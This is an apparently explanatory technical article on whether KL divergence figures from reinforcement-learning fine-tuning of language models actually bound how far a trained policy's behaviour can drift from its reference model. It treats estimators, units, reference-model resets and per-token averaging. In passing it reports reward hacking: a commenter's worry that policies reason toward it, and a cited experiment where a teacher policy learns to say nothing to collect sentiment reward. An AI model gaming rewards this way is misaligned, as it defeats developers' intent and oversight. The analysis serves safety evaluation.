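# Whether reported KL values in language model fine-tuning measure divergence from the reference model

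## What a KL value is, and what a budget argument needs from it

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and the user sees one response sampled from these probabilities. Further training changes the probabilities, and training reports often summarize the change as a KL divergence between the new model and the old one. Some safety arguments treat that figure as a budget. If the old model almost never did a certain harmful thing, and the new model differs from it only a little, then the new model cannot do it often either. This reasoning is valid under certain conditions, which a reported figure may not meet.

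### Fine-tuning with a KL penalty

The training in question is usually reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a set of prompts. A scoring procedure gives each response a number, the reward, and an optimiser changes the model's weights to make high-reward responses more probable. The reward may come from a second model that predicts human preferences, or from an automatic check. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies automatic rewards, which are 1 if a maths answer or program is correct and 0 otherwise.

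No reward captures everything a developer wants, and training on reward alone can produce text that scores well and is of no use to anyone. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists repeated passages, switches of language and readable mathematics that arrives at badly wrong answers. Developers therefore keep a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from it. The policy then maximises

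$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where x is a prompt from the training collection D, y a response, r the reward, π the policy and π_ref the reference model. The weight β is the KL coefficient. It sets how much reward a given amount of divergence must earn to be worth having. Most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still used this penalty in 2026, according to Lambert.

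### The definition, worked by hand

For a single prompt, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\,\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The logarithm inside the sum, called the log-ratio of a response, is the log of the response's probability under the policy minus the log of its probability under the reference model. It is positive for responses that training made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses drawn from the policy. This average is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

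Suppose every response to some prompt either refuses or complies. The reference model refuses 90 percent of the time, and after training the policy refuses 50 percent of the time. Then

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} = -0.294 + 0.805 = 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

Exchanging the roles of the two models gives the forward KL, in which the average runs over responses drawn from the reference model:

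$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

So the same pair of models has two divergences. The policy-first version, which Lambert and much of the literature call "reverse KL", is attractive for safety. It is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference model, so a policy at a finite KL from the reference model can't produce anything the reference model couldn't. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prefer KL to other penalties for this reason. Forward KL lacks this property because a response that the reference model never gives contributes nothing to its average.

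The coefficient β alone does not determine the divergence. Lambert shows that the policy maximising the penalised objective multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. With a reward of 1 for passing, 0 for failing, and β = 0.5, this multiplies the odds of passing by about 7.4. If the reference model passes 10 percent of the time, the new policy passes 45 percent of the time, at a KL of 0.41 nats. If the reference model passes 1 percent of the time, the same β gives a 7 percent pass rate and a KL of 0.08 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target.

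### Why a reported value is an estimate

The sum in the definition runs over every string the model could produce, which is an infinite set. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, see no reason to expect an efficient way to compute the sum exactly for neural language models. Limiting the length hardly helps, because a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) allows more than 10^500 responses of 100 tokens.

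A developer can compute the log-ratio of one response. The policy generates the response, and both the policy and the reference model assign a log-probability to each of its tokens. Summing these for each model and subtracting the reference model's total from the policy's gives the log-ratio, and averaging over many sampled responses gives an estimate of the KL. In the refusal example, where the true KL is 0.51, a single draw yields either −0.59 or 1.61. The average of four draws is below zero 5 times in 16, although the true divergence cannot be negative. Other estimators behave better than this plain average, but they also rely on samples. For models that answer prompts, reports also average over a corpus of prompts.

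### From a KL value to a limit on behaviour

Cohen and colleagues describe the hope behind the penalty: a very bad outcome that is unlikely under the reference model stays very unlikely under a policy close to it. One inequality puts numbers on this. Pick any behaviour, meaning any set of complete responses that someone could in principle sort from the rest. Let e be its probability under the reference model, p its probability under the policy, and K the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole responses. Then

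$$p \ln\frac{p}{e} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-e} \;\le\; K$$

The left side is the binary KL between p and e, calculated as in the refusal example. *ThinkSafe* (2026) and *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) both prove the inequality by splitting the full sum in two. The whole-response KL equals the binary KL, plus p times the divergence among responses that show the behaviour, plus (1 − p) times the divergence among responses that do not. The added terms cannot be negative, so the binary KL is at most the whole-response KL.

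The inequality also sets a lower bound on the divergence needed to produce a desired change. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses it to find the least divergence training needs to raise a success rate from one level to another. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) computes the smallest budget that could reverse a model's preference between two options. This budget grows faster and faster as the original preference approaches certainty.

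In a budget argument, K is known and p is unknown. If a behaviour has e at one in a million and the whole-response KL is 2 nats, the largest p that satisfies the inequality is about 18 percent, nearly 180,000 times e. So small a KL allows so large a rise because KL is an average. Responses that show the behaviour have a log-ratio of about 12.1, all the others have about −0.2, and a mixture of 18 percent and 82 percent averages to 2. Once K exceeds ln(1/e), here 13.8 nats, p = 1 satisfies the inequality.

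| Whole-response KL (nats) | Largest p if e is one in a million | Largest p if e is one in a hundred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 8% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 36% |
| 2 | 18% | 58% |
| 5 | 41% | 100% |
| 10 | 76% | 100% |
| 14 | 100% | 100% |

A slightly looser bound, p ≤ (K + 0.69) / ln(1/e), can be computed without a solver. With K at 2 nats and e at one in a million, it gives 19.5 percent. Because e enters only through its logarithm, a much safer reference model lowers the bound less than one might expect. Lowering e a thousandfold, to one in a billion, reduces the tighter bound from 18 percent to 11 percent.

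*When Thoughts Become Memory* gives the distribution that reaches these worst cases exactly. That distribution comes from multiplying the probability of every response that shows the behaviour by one factor, and that of every other response by a second factor. Lambert's optimal policy under a pass/fail reward has the same form. If that reward passes exactly the responses that show the unwanted behaviour, KL-penalised training that reaches its optimum produces the worst case for the KL it uses.

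Cohen and colleagues showed how much a policy's behavior can change within a KL budget of 20 nats. They trained a policy to play a teacher in a chat, with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and used the open model Mixtral as both the student and the reference model. A fixed coefficient had failed to hold the divergence down, so they built an architecture that capped the total KL over each 256-token episode at 10 or 20 nats. Under the 20-nat cap, the teacher learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, silence was the likely continuation under the reference model too, so it added almost nothing to the KL. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained model's teaching to that of the 20-nat policy 89 percent of the time.

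A commenter on the forum post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* suspects that the penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to restrain a model's long-term plans, so that a policy can reason its way to blatant reward hacking (earning reward in a way the developer did not intend) in well-written prose. The inequality applies to plans as well as style, because a plan that shows up in the response is a behaviour like any other. At a KL of 0.1 nats, a plan with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model can rise to at most about 1 percent. At the 10 or 20 nats of the teacher experiment, the commenter is right for practical purposes, at least about plans that the reference model would produce once in several thousand responses.

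Other published bounds take a divergence as input, but they are not interchangeable. By Pinsker's inequality, no behaviour's probability can change by more than the square root of K/2. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this inequality to limit how much further a flawed reward can drift from the true one, and warns that the result can be loose. It is very loose for rare behaviours: at 0.1 nats it allows a rise of 22 percentage points where the binary KL allows about 1, and at 2 nats it allows any change. Cho and colleagues give a worst-case limit on the change in a model's safety rate using the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared probability ratio under the reference model, minus one. A KL value does not bound that divergence. In the example with e at one in a million and p at 18 percent, their limit is about 180, although a rate cannot exceed 1.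 Their stronger result, that safety does not change at all, assumes that safety and task success are statistically independent under the reference model, and does not use a measured KL.

### The premises

The binary-KL inequality is a theorem, so a budget argument that uses it can be wrong only if its inputs are wrong. The argument has five premises about those inputs, and each later section tests one.

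1. K covers whole responses. The probabilities e and p refer to complete responses, so a figure per token, or for one next-token distribution, cannot stand in for K. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think in total divergence for the same reason: in their longer chats, at the same total and therefore a lower value per token, the teacher fell silent at least as often.

2. K describes the policy as people run it. Sampling temperature, truncation and reasoning mode all change the distribution over responses while the weights stay the same. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, switched on the thinking mode of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and saw its rate of unsafe answers go from 31.7 to 40.8 percent.

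3. K and e refer to the same, named reference model. Closeness does not pass along a chain. Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy and a trusted demonstrator can each lie within a tiny KL of one base model while the policy's KL from the demonstrator is infinite. Their silent teacher is a practical case. Since e^10 is about 22,000, a policy within 10 nats of human conversation could make silence certain only if at least one human teacher in 22,000 behaved that way, and they doubt that even one does. The policy was within 10 nats of Mixtral all the same.

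4. K comes from the prompts in question. An average over one prompt set can be small while the value on some other prompt is large, and a system prompt counts as part of the prompt. Latif and colleagues trained with a safety instruction in place and removed it for testing, so a KL value from their training context would have left the test context unmeasured. *ThinkSafe* attaches a similar reservation to its own proof, which does not establish that good behaviour carries over to a different prompt distribution.

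5. K is the true divergence or an upper bound on it. An estimate that falls below the truth makes the permitted p too small, and the error then favours the conclusion that the model is safe. A coefficient β in the training objective supplies no upper bound by itself.

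## Finding out which divergence a report gives

A budget argument needs the whole-response KL divergence of the policy from a named reference model, in nats. The figure labelled "KL" in a training report may be some other quantity, such as the weight on the penalty, an average per token, or the divergence from a checkpoint only a few hundred steps old. Five questions settle which one it is:

1. Is the number a KL value, or the coefficient β on the KL penalty?
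2. Is it in nats or in bits?
3. Does it add up the tokens of a response, or average over them?
4. Does the average run over responses from the policy or from the reference model?
5. Which model was the reference when the developers took the measurement?

The last question causes the most trouble in recent reports, because developers now often replace the reference model while training is under way.

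### Values and coefficients

Early developers sometimes chose a target KL in advance. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) penalised divergence from the starting model and either held β constant or varied it during training to reach a target KL. In the second case, readers can use the target to estimate how far the policy moved from the starting model, provided the adjustment worked.

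Several recent reports on reasoning models give β but no target. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports a β of 0.001 for R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, used 0.0001 for a long run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used the same value on a trillion-parameter model.

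A hurried reader could mistake these coefficients for very small KL values. In the penalised objective, a β of 0.001 subtracts one unit of reward for every 1,000 nats of divergence. If the KL itself were 0.001 nats, Pinsker's inequality implies that no behaviour's probability could change by more than about 2 percentage points. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose far more than that during training, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

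Those two accuracies also give a lower bound on the missing value. With e = 0.156 and p = 0.779, the binary KL is 0.96 nats, so the whole-response KL of the trained model from the base model, averaged over the AIME problems, is at least that. The bound holds even though the pass rates are averaged over problems first, because averaging can only lower the result. The true value is probably much larger, since the model also learned to write far longer responses. However, a budget argument requires an upper bound, which can't be derived from benchmark scores.

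Other reports give even less information. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) sets out the training objective and the KL estimator in full but leaves β as a symbol. A single value might not have described the run, because the developers found that the best penalty strength differs between domains and that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics. *DeepTool* (2026), on training models to alternate between reasoning and tool calls, includes a KL term in the loss function and gives its formula, but the table of settings puts β at 0.0, which switches the penalty off. A reader who saw only the formula would wrongly conclude that the penalty was applied.

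In the same appendix, *DeepTool* also credits the clipping of probability ratios with preventing excessive deviation from the reference policy. In the usual form of the algorithm, the clipped ratio compares the policy with the copy of itself that sampled the current batch. Clipping therefore restrains individual updates, but many small updates can still move the policy far from the reference model.

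Some developers drop the KL penalty on purpose. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) cites freer exploration and lower memory use as motives. Dropping the penalty saves memory because the reference model doesn't have to stay loaded, but without that model the KL can't be measured during training. Such a run may have no KL value unless someone computes it afterwards.

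The table compares the KL information these papers report alongside their training settings. The third column describes the KL term or objective as printed in each paper, but the logged value may follow a different convention.

| Work | KL figure | How the formula treats tokens | Reference model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ziegler and colleagues | β constant, or varied to reach a chosen KL value | Whole responses | Starting model |
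| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero run | β = 0.001 | Whole responses | Latest policy, replaced every 400 steps |
| Liu and colleagues | β = 0.0001, with KL plotted as a curve | Whole responses | Recent policy, replaced at irregular intervals |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Neither a β nor a value | Average over each response | Not identified beside the objective |
| Shah and colleagues | β up to 1, with forward KL plotted as a curve | Average over the batch | Starting model throughout |
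| *DeepTool* | β = 0.0 | Average over the group of responses | Named only as the reference policy |
| Tang and colleagues | β = 0.0001 in the first stage, no penalty later | Sum over tokens | Latest checkpoint, replaced every 400 steps |

Only two of the seven rows contain measured values, both as curves. One curve restarts whenever the reference model changes, and the other shows the forward KL, which cannot be used as K.

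### Units, direction and averaging

Most formulas in this literature write "log" without a base. The base is usually e, and sometimes you can tell this from the formula. For example, a common estimator, k3, contains the probability ratio, which software calculates as the exponential of a difference of logs. This calculation gives the ratio only if the logs are natural logs.

Confusion is more likely when someone compares a KL value in nats with a rarity in bits. A one-in-a-million behaviour has a threshold of 13.8 nats, or 19.9 bits. At a KL of 14 nats, the inequality no longer limits that behaviour, but a reader who compared 14 with 19.9 would think it still did.

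Mistaking the direction can cause a larger error. In the previous section's worst case, a one-in-a-million behaviour rises to 18 percent at a reverse KL of 2 nats. The forward KL is 0.2 nats, because responses drawn from the reference model almost never include the behaviour, and the remaining responses have lost less than a fifth of their probability. Someone who used 0.2 as K in the inequality would conclude that the behaviour can occur at most 2.2 percent of the time.

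The penalty terms in the table all put the policy first, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes this as the default in verl, a widely used training library. Measurements made for analysis may put the reference model first instead. Shah and colleagues penalised the policy-first KL in training, then plotted the forward KL of their checkpoints from the base model to understand why two versions of the penalty performed differently. One version showed a lower forward KL, but this does not establish that its policy-first KL was also lower.

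The date of a KL figure is a clue to whether it is a total or an average. According to *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026), early work on human feedback, including InstructGPT and a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues, subtracted a KL penalty for the whole response from the reward. Penalties on single tokens became popular with reasoning models, largely through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that rewards each response relative to the average of a group sampled for the same prompt. A figure from the earlier literature is therefore more likely to be a total, and one from a GRPO run an average per token. This is only a starting guess, because a developer can log a different quantity from the one in the objective.

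The printed formula may not show which divergence was computed either. *DeepSeek-R1* writes the estimator with the probabilities of a whole response, while *DeepSeek-V3.2*, describing the same algorithm, writes the estimator for single tokens and divides by the response length. Yet Zhang and Ba list R1 among the works that use a token-level penalty. Tang and colleagues print the exact divergence between next-token distributions, but their settings name k3, which uses only the sampled token. If an argument about a KL budget depends on which divergence was used, the code is better evidence than the formula.

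### What a training library logs

Many developers take their KL code from an open-source library. Shah and colleagues name TRL, verl and OpenRLHF among the libraries that build the KL estimate for a whole response from single-token terms. Libraries also let developers choose whether to put the KL in the reward or the loss, and which estimator to use. The k1 estimator is the plain log-ratio, and k3 adds a correction to it so that the result is never negative.

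To put k1 into the reward in verl, a developer turns on a reward option and sets the penalty type to "kl", which is verl's name for that estimator. In OpenRLHF, the developer selects "k1" and leaves the KL loss option off. SkyRL has a similar pair of settings, and Prime-RL appears to have removed its KL loss term. None of these settings determines how the token terms are combined in the log, so a dashboard field named "kl" could show a total in one library and a mean in another.

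The documentation of PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, a function in the torchrl library, is unusually explicit that the function returns one KL estimate per token and leaves any summing or averaging to the programmer. The library's GRPO loss and supervised fine-tuning loss use the same formula but combine the estimates before returning them.

The direction of the divergence this function estimates depends on the order of its arguments. Suppose the policy samples a token, giving it a log-probability of −1, and the reference model gives it −2. The function returns 0.37 with the arguments in the correct order and 0.72 with them swapped. Both values are positive and plausible, so the mistake would be hard to notice in a log. The example in the documentation uses identical log-probabilities, so it returns zeros in either order.

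Anyone with access to the code can run a better test by setting the estimator to k1 and giving the logging code two invented responses. The first has 10 tokens, each with a log-ratio of 0.1, and the second has 90 tokens, each with a log-ratio of 0.3.

| Logged result | What the code does |
| --- | --- |
| 14 | Adds up each response, then averages over responses |
| 0.28 | Averages over all 100 tokens together |
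| 0.20 | Averages within each response, then over responses |

A negative result means the two models are in the wrong order. Only code that gives a result of 14 is logging an estimate of the whole-response KL. If the code behind a published report is private, the developer would have to state which of these calculations produced the figure.

### Reference models that change during training

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and its developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. A KL value measured against that reference therefore covers at most 400 steps, less than 4 percent of the run. Each replacement resets the KL to zero without changing the policy.

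GRPO also compares the policy with a third model, the copy that sampled the current batch, often called the old policy. The run used each batch of 8,192 responses for 16 updates, so this copy was never more than 15 steps behind. A "KL" from such a run could measure divergence over a gap of 15, 400 or 10,400 steps, and only the largest is the gap from the base model.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* uses the KL from the old policy as well as the KL from the reference model. For each response, it averages over tokens the log-ratio of the old policy's probability to the current policy's. If the average exceeds a threshold and the response scored below its group's mean, training ignores the response's reward signal. This average also picks up numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model. It helps keep training stable but does not measure the distance from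 the starting model.

Developers replace the reference model because the policy has moved far from it. *DeepSeek-R1* says that the policy can diverge significantly from the initial reference over thousands of steps, and that periodic updates balance exploration against stability. Tang and colleagues replace theirs every 400 steps so that it stays relevant as the policy improves. Their description of the method calls the reference model "frozen", which it is between replacements, but they mention the replacements only later, among the settings.

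Liu and colleagues trained in eight successive runs and made what they call hard resets, replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarting the optimiser. They found that the KL term could otherwise come to dominate the loss and slow learning. They had no fixed schedule and reset when validation scores fell or stopped improving, in some cases after a sudden rise in the KL. This is a sensible way to rescue a training run, but it restarts the KL curve when someone checking a KL budget would most want to see the readings.

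### Why stage values do not add up

One might hope to recover the total by adding the KL values from just before each reset. A simple example shows how far wrong this can go. Replace the language model with a bell curve, a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, and let training move only its mean. The KL divergence between two such curves with means a and b is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(a,1)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(b,1)\big) = \frac{(a-b)^2}{2}$$

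The log-ratio at a point x is half of (x − b)² − (x − a)². Over draws from the first curve, (x − b)² averages 1 + (a − b)² and (x − a)² averages 1, so the log-ratio averages (a − b)²/2, which is the formula.

A stage of 2 nats moves the mean by 2. Ten such stages in one direction move it by 20, so the final curve is 20²/2 = 200 nats from the starting one, although the ten stage values sum to 20. In general, after n equal stages in one direction, the KL between the final curve and the starting one is n² times that of a single stage, while the sum of the stage values is n times as large.

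The error makes the bound in the budget argument wrong. If the behaviour is any value above 19, its probability under the starting curve is about e^−184, which is effectively zero. With K at 20, the inequality limits its probability under the final curve to at most 11 percent, but the actual probability is 84 percent.

The sum can also be too large. If the stages alternate between moving the mean up and moving it down, the curve ends where it began, so the total KL is zero, but the stage values still sum to 20. In ten dimensions, if each stage moves the mean at right angles to all the others, the total equals the sum. So the stage values don't determine the total unless we also know how the directions relate. The problem is worse for distributions in general than for Gaussians. In Cohen and colleagues' example, two steps with tiny divergences produce an infinite divergence overall.

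Successive stages of language model training should tend to shift the policy in the same direction because the reward stays the same. Lambert's formula gives the exact effect when each stage reaches its optimum. The first stage multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), up to rescaling. After a reset, the second stage multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again. Ten stages therefore give the same policy as a single stage with β ten times smaller. Real runs stop short of the optimum between resets, so the formula shows the tendency but not the size of the effect in any particular run.

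If the developer resets the reference model after every stage, the pass/fail example from the previous section (β = 0.5, starting pass rate of 10 percent) develops as follows.

| Stage | Pass rate at the end | KL from the current reference | KL from the starting model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.09 | 2.15 |

The stage values sum to 0.86 nats, well under half the true total. They shrink from one stage to the next, so a developer watching the log would see a policy that seems to be settling near its reference, even though its divergence from the starting model keeps growing. The discrepancy is smaller than in the Gaussian example because the pass rate cannot exceed 100 percent, which caps the total at 2.3 nats. With an uncapped reward, the total could keep rising.

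### Moving-average anchors

A reference model can also change a little at every step. Zhang and Ba use an exponential moving average of the policy's weights, which they call an anchor. After each update, the anchor's weights θ_ema move slightly towards the policy's weights θ:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ema}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\mathrm{ema}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta$$

The constant η lies between 0 and 1, and values near 1 make the anchor change slowly. Gorbatovski et al. and Ramé et al. had already used such anchors in 2024 to train models on human preferences. Zhang and Ba combined theirs with a new KL estimator and raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8 to 53.9 percent. Developers therefore have a practical reason to adopt the method, regardless of how it affects what the logged KL means.

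If the policy moves at a steady speed v, the anchor follows at a constant distance. At each step, the averaging multiplies the gap between them by η and the policy's movement adds v, so the two effects balance when the gap equals v/(1 − η). Zhang and Ba reach a similar result for language models with slowly changing gradients, where the gap settles at a constant as long as the learning rate and β are not too large.

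In the Gaussian example, if the mean moves by 0.02 per step and η is 0.99, the gap between the policy's mean and the anchor's settles at 2, and the KL from the anchor settles at 2 nats. After 1,000 steps the mean has moved by 20, so the KL from the starting point is 200 nats, but the logged value is still 2. If the policy then stopped moving, the anchor would catch up and the logged value would fall towards zero.

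So the KL from a moving-average anchor reflects how fast the policy has been changing lately. The curve can stay flat while the policy moves steadily away from the starting model, and a falling curve may mean only that training has slowed. A budget argument would also lack a measured e, even with a correct K, because the anchor is a blend of past weights that nobody normally evaluates.

### Measuring from the starting model

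Even with a fixed reference, a KL value from one training stage seldom covers all of a model's training. DeepSeek-AI made R1 by fine-tuning on example conversations, applying reinforcement learning, and then doing another round of each. A KL value from the last stage would leave out the earlier ones. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a process that raises a similar problem, in which the developers trained specialist models for several domains, trained the final model on their output, and then applied reinforcement learning to it.

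The first-stage KL in *Ring-Zero* is for a model that the developers did not train further. They collected responses from that model, shortened them, and fine-tuned the original base model on them. They then trained the new model through two more stages of reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The first-stage model influenced the final one only through its responses, so its KL from any reference puts no limit on the final model's behaviour.

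A developer can avoid all these difficulties by keeping the checkpoint whose behaviour supplies e. After training, the developer can sample responses from the final policy to estimate its KL from that checkpoint. The resets and intermediate stages do not matter, because the calculation uses only these two models. Shah and colleagues similarly measured the KL between the original base model and checkpoints trained with two versions of the penalty, though in the forward direction.

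Outsiders can do the same when both sets of weights are public. NVIDIA released the model that Liu and colleagues trained, and its starting point, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, is also public. Anyone with suitable hardware could estimate the KL between the two, across every reset in the run. If a model's weights are private, the developer has to make the measurement, and outsiders can usefully ask for the whole-response KL of the released policy from a named checkpoint.

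## Converting between per-token and whole-response values

To use a per-token mean in a budget argument, a reader must convert it into a whole-response total. Multiplying the mean by the token count can give a total that is wrong by a factor of ten, because there is more than one way to average over tokens and the count may include text that the policy did not write.

### The chain rule

A language model writes one token at a time and stops when it picks a special end-of-response token. The probability of a response is therefore a product. If the response has T tokens and the end token occupies position T + 1, then

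$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T+1} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where y_{<t} is the prefix, meaning everything in the response before position t. The reference model's probability factors in the same way. Logarithms turn the products into sums, so the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens.

The whole-response KL is the average of that sum over responses from the policy. Now hold one prefix fixed and look at the next position. The policy draws the next token from its own next-token distribution, so the average log-ratio at that position is, by definition, the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. Putting this average in place of each token's log-ratio gives the chain rule:

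$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T+1} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The rule is exact, however strongly the tokens depend on one another.

Suppose the first token determines whether a response refuses or complies, with the same rates as in the earlier refusal example, so that this position contributes 0.51 nats. The two models continue identically after refusing, but their continuations differ by 0.2 nats after they agree to help. Half of the policy's responses comply, so the whole-response KL is 0.51 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.61 nats. If the prefixes came from the reference model instead, which complies only 10 percent of the time, the sum would be 0.51 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.53 nats, which is neither the KL nor the forward KL.

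### What length does to a per-token value

If the two models also agreed on how to continue after complying, the total KL would be 0.51 nats, all of it at the first token. Over a 200-token response, that averages 0.0026 nats per token. A reader could easily dismiss that average, even though compliance has risen from 10 to 50 percent.

A mean of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 200 tokens and 100 nats over 10,000. The table applies the binary-KL inequality to such totals for a behaviour that occurs once in a million responses from the reference model.

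| Response length (tokens) | Whole-response KL at 0.01 nats per token | Largest p if e is one in a million | Per-token KL at which the limit disappears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 2 | 18% | 0.069 |
| 500 | 5 | 41% | 0.028 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 76% | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100% | 0.0014 |

Reasoning models are near the bottom of this table. Tang and colleagues compared five models on the AIME problems that all five had solved. Their own model averaged 6,368 reasoning tokens, less than half as many as the others. At 0.01 nats per token, a response of that length has a KL of about 64 nats, and an average response from the other models would have more than 127. A policy would have to average about 0.0003 nats per token to stay within 2 nats over 6,368 tokens.

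A bound from September 2026 shows how quickly length can use up a guarantee. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, ask how far a model's diversity can differ from that of the people it imitates. They measure diversity by the probability that two independent responses to one prompt match, or more loosely by their average similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between the model's figure and the human one is at most

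$$\sqrt{L \cdot \overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\mathrm{tok}}}$$

where L is the mean response length, with the end token included, and the other factor is the mean KL per token. The divergence here runs from the human distribution to the model. At 0.01 nats per token the bound is 0.32 for a 10-token response, and it reaches 1 at 100 tokens. No gap can exceed 1, so once the total passes one nat the bound is true and useless. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that it is not informative for their own programming experiment, where responses can run to hundreds of tokens. The binary-KL inequality lasts longer for rare behaviours, but at the same rate it stops limiting a one-in-a-million behaviour after about 1,400 tokens.

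People divide by length because totals from different texts are not comparable. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) estimates KL divergences among 1,018 public models from their log-probabilities on 10,000 text snippets averaging 972 bytes each. The models use different tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens), so the paper divides by bytes and reports bits per byte. Llama 3 8B and a fine-tuned variant of it are 0.010 apart, and the base and chat versions of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model are 0.364 apart. Multiplying by 972 bytes and by 0.693 nats per bit gives totals of 7 and 245 nats. Neither total can serve as K, because the method uses fixed texts and an approximation based on the variance of the log-ratio, but they show that a large divergence can look small after division by length.

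### When training changes the length

Training often makes responses longer, which creates more positions at which the models can differ. Stopping later is itself a divergence from the reference model, though it can add surprisingly little to the KL.

A policy can double its average response length with only a small KL from the reference model. Suppose the reference model ends its response with probability 1/200 at every position, the policy does so with probability 1/400, and both have the same distribution over tokens when they continue. The average length then doubles from 200 to 400 tokens. The KL at each position is the binary KL between 1/400 and 1/200, about 0.00077 nats, which adds up to 0.31 nats over 400 positions. A tenfold increase in length would give 6.7 nats. Doubling the length would give a larger KL if the reference model's lengths clustered tightly around 200, since it would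 then rarely produce a 400-token response.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) found a similar mismatch in an older experiment, reported in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human preferences with several methods and compared each result's estimated KL from the starting model with its average response length. Some settings of two standard methods, DPO and IPO, nearly doubled the length, but the estimated KL did not reflect this well. Gui and colleagues note that KL is hard to estimate from samples and that policies with the same KL may behave very differently. The stopping example supports the second explanation, at least in part, because doubling the length can add very little to the true KL even though a reader would notice it at once.

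### Pooled means and means of means

Suppose one response has 100 tokens at 0.10 nats per token, for a total of 10 nats, and another has 1,900 tokens at 0.01 nats per token, for a total of 19 nats. The mean whole-response KL is 14.5 nats, and the mean length is 1,000 tokens.

| Figure in the report | Value | Value times mean length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of the whole-response totals | 14.5 nats | no conversion needed |
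| Pooled mean over all 2,000 tokens | 0.0145 nats per token | 14.5 nats |
| Mean of the two per-response means | 0.055 nats per token | 55 nats |

Multiplying the pooled per-token mean by the mean response length always gives the mean KL per response. The pooled mean is the summed KL of all responses divided by the number of tokens, and the mean length is the number of tokens divided by the number of responses, so the number of tokens cancels. The mean of the responses' per-token means gives a 100-token response as much weight as a 1,900-token one, so it converts correctly only when length and per-token KL are uncorrelated.

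Here 55 is larger than the true mean, so the error is on the cautious side. If the two rates were exchanged, so that the short response had 0.01 nats per token and the long one 0.10, the totals would be 1 and 190 nats. The true mean would then be 95.5, but the mean of means would still be 0.055, which converts to 55. Using 55 in a budget argument would make the limit too low. This could happen in a real run if the policy had changed most on hard problems and also wrote its longest responses to them.

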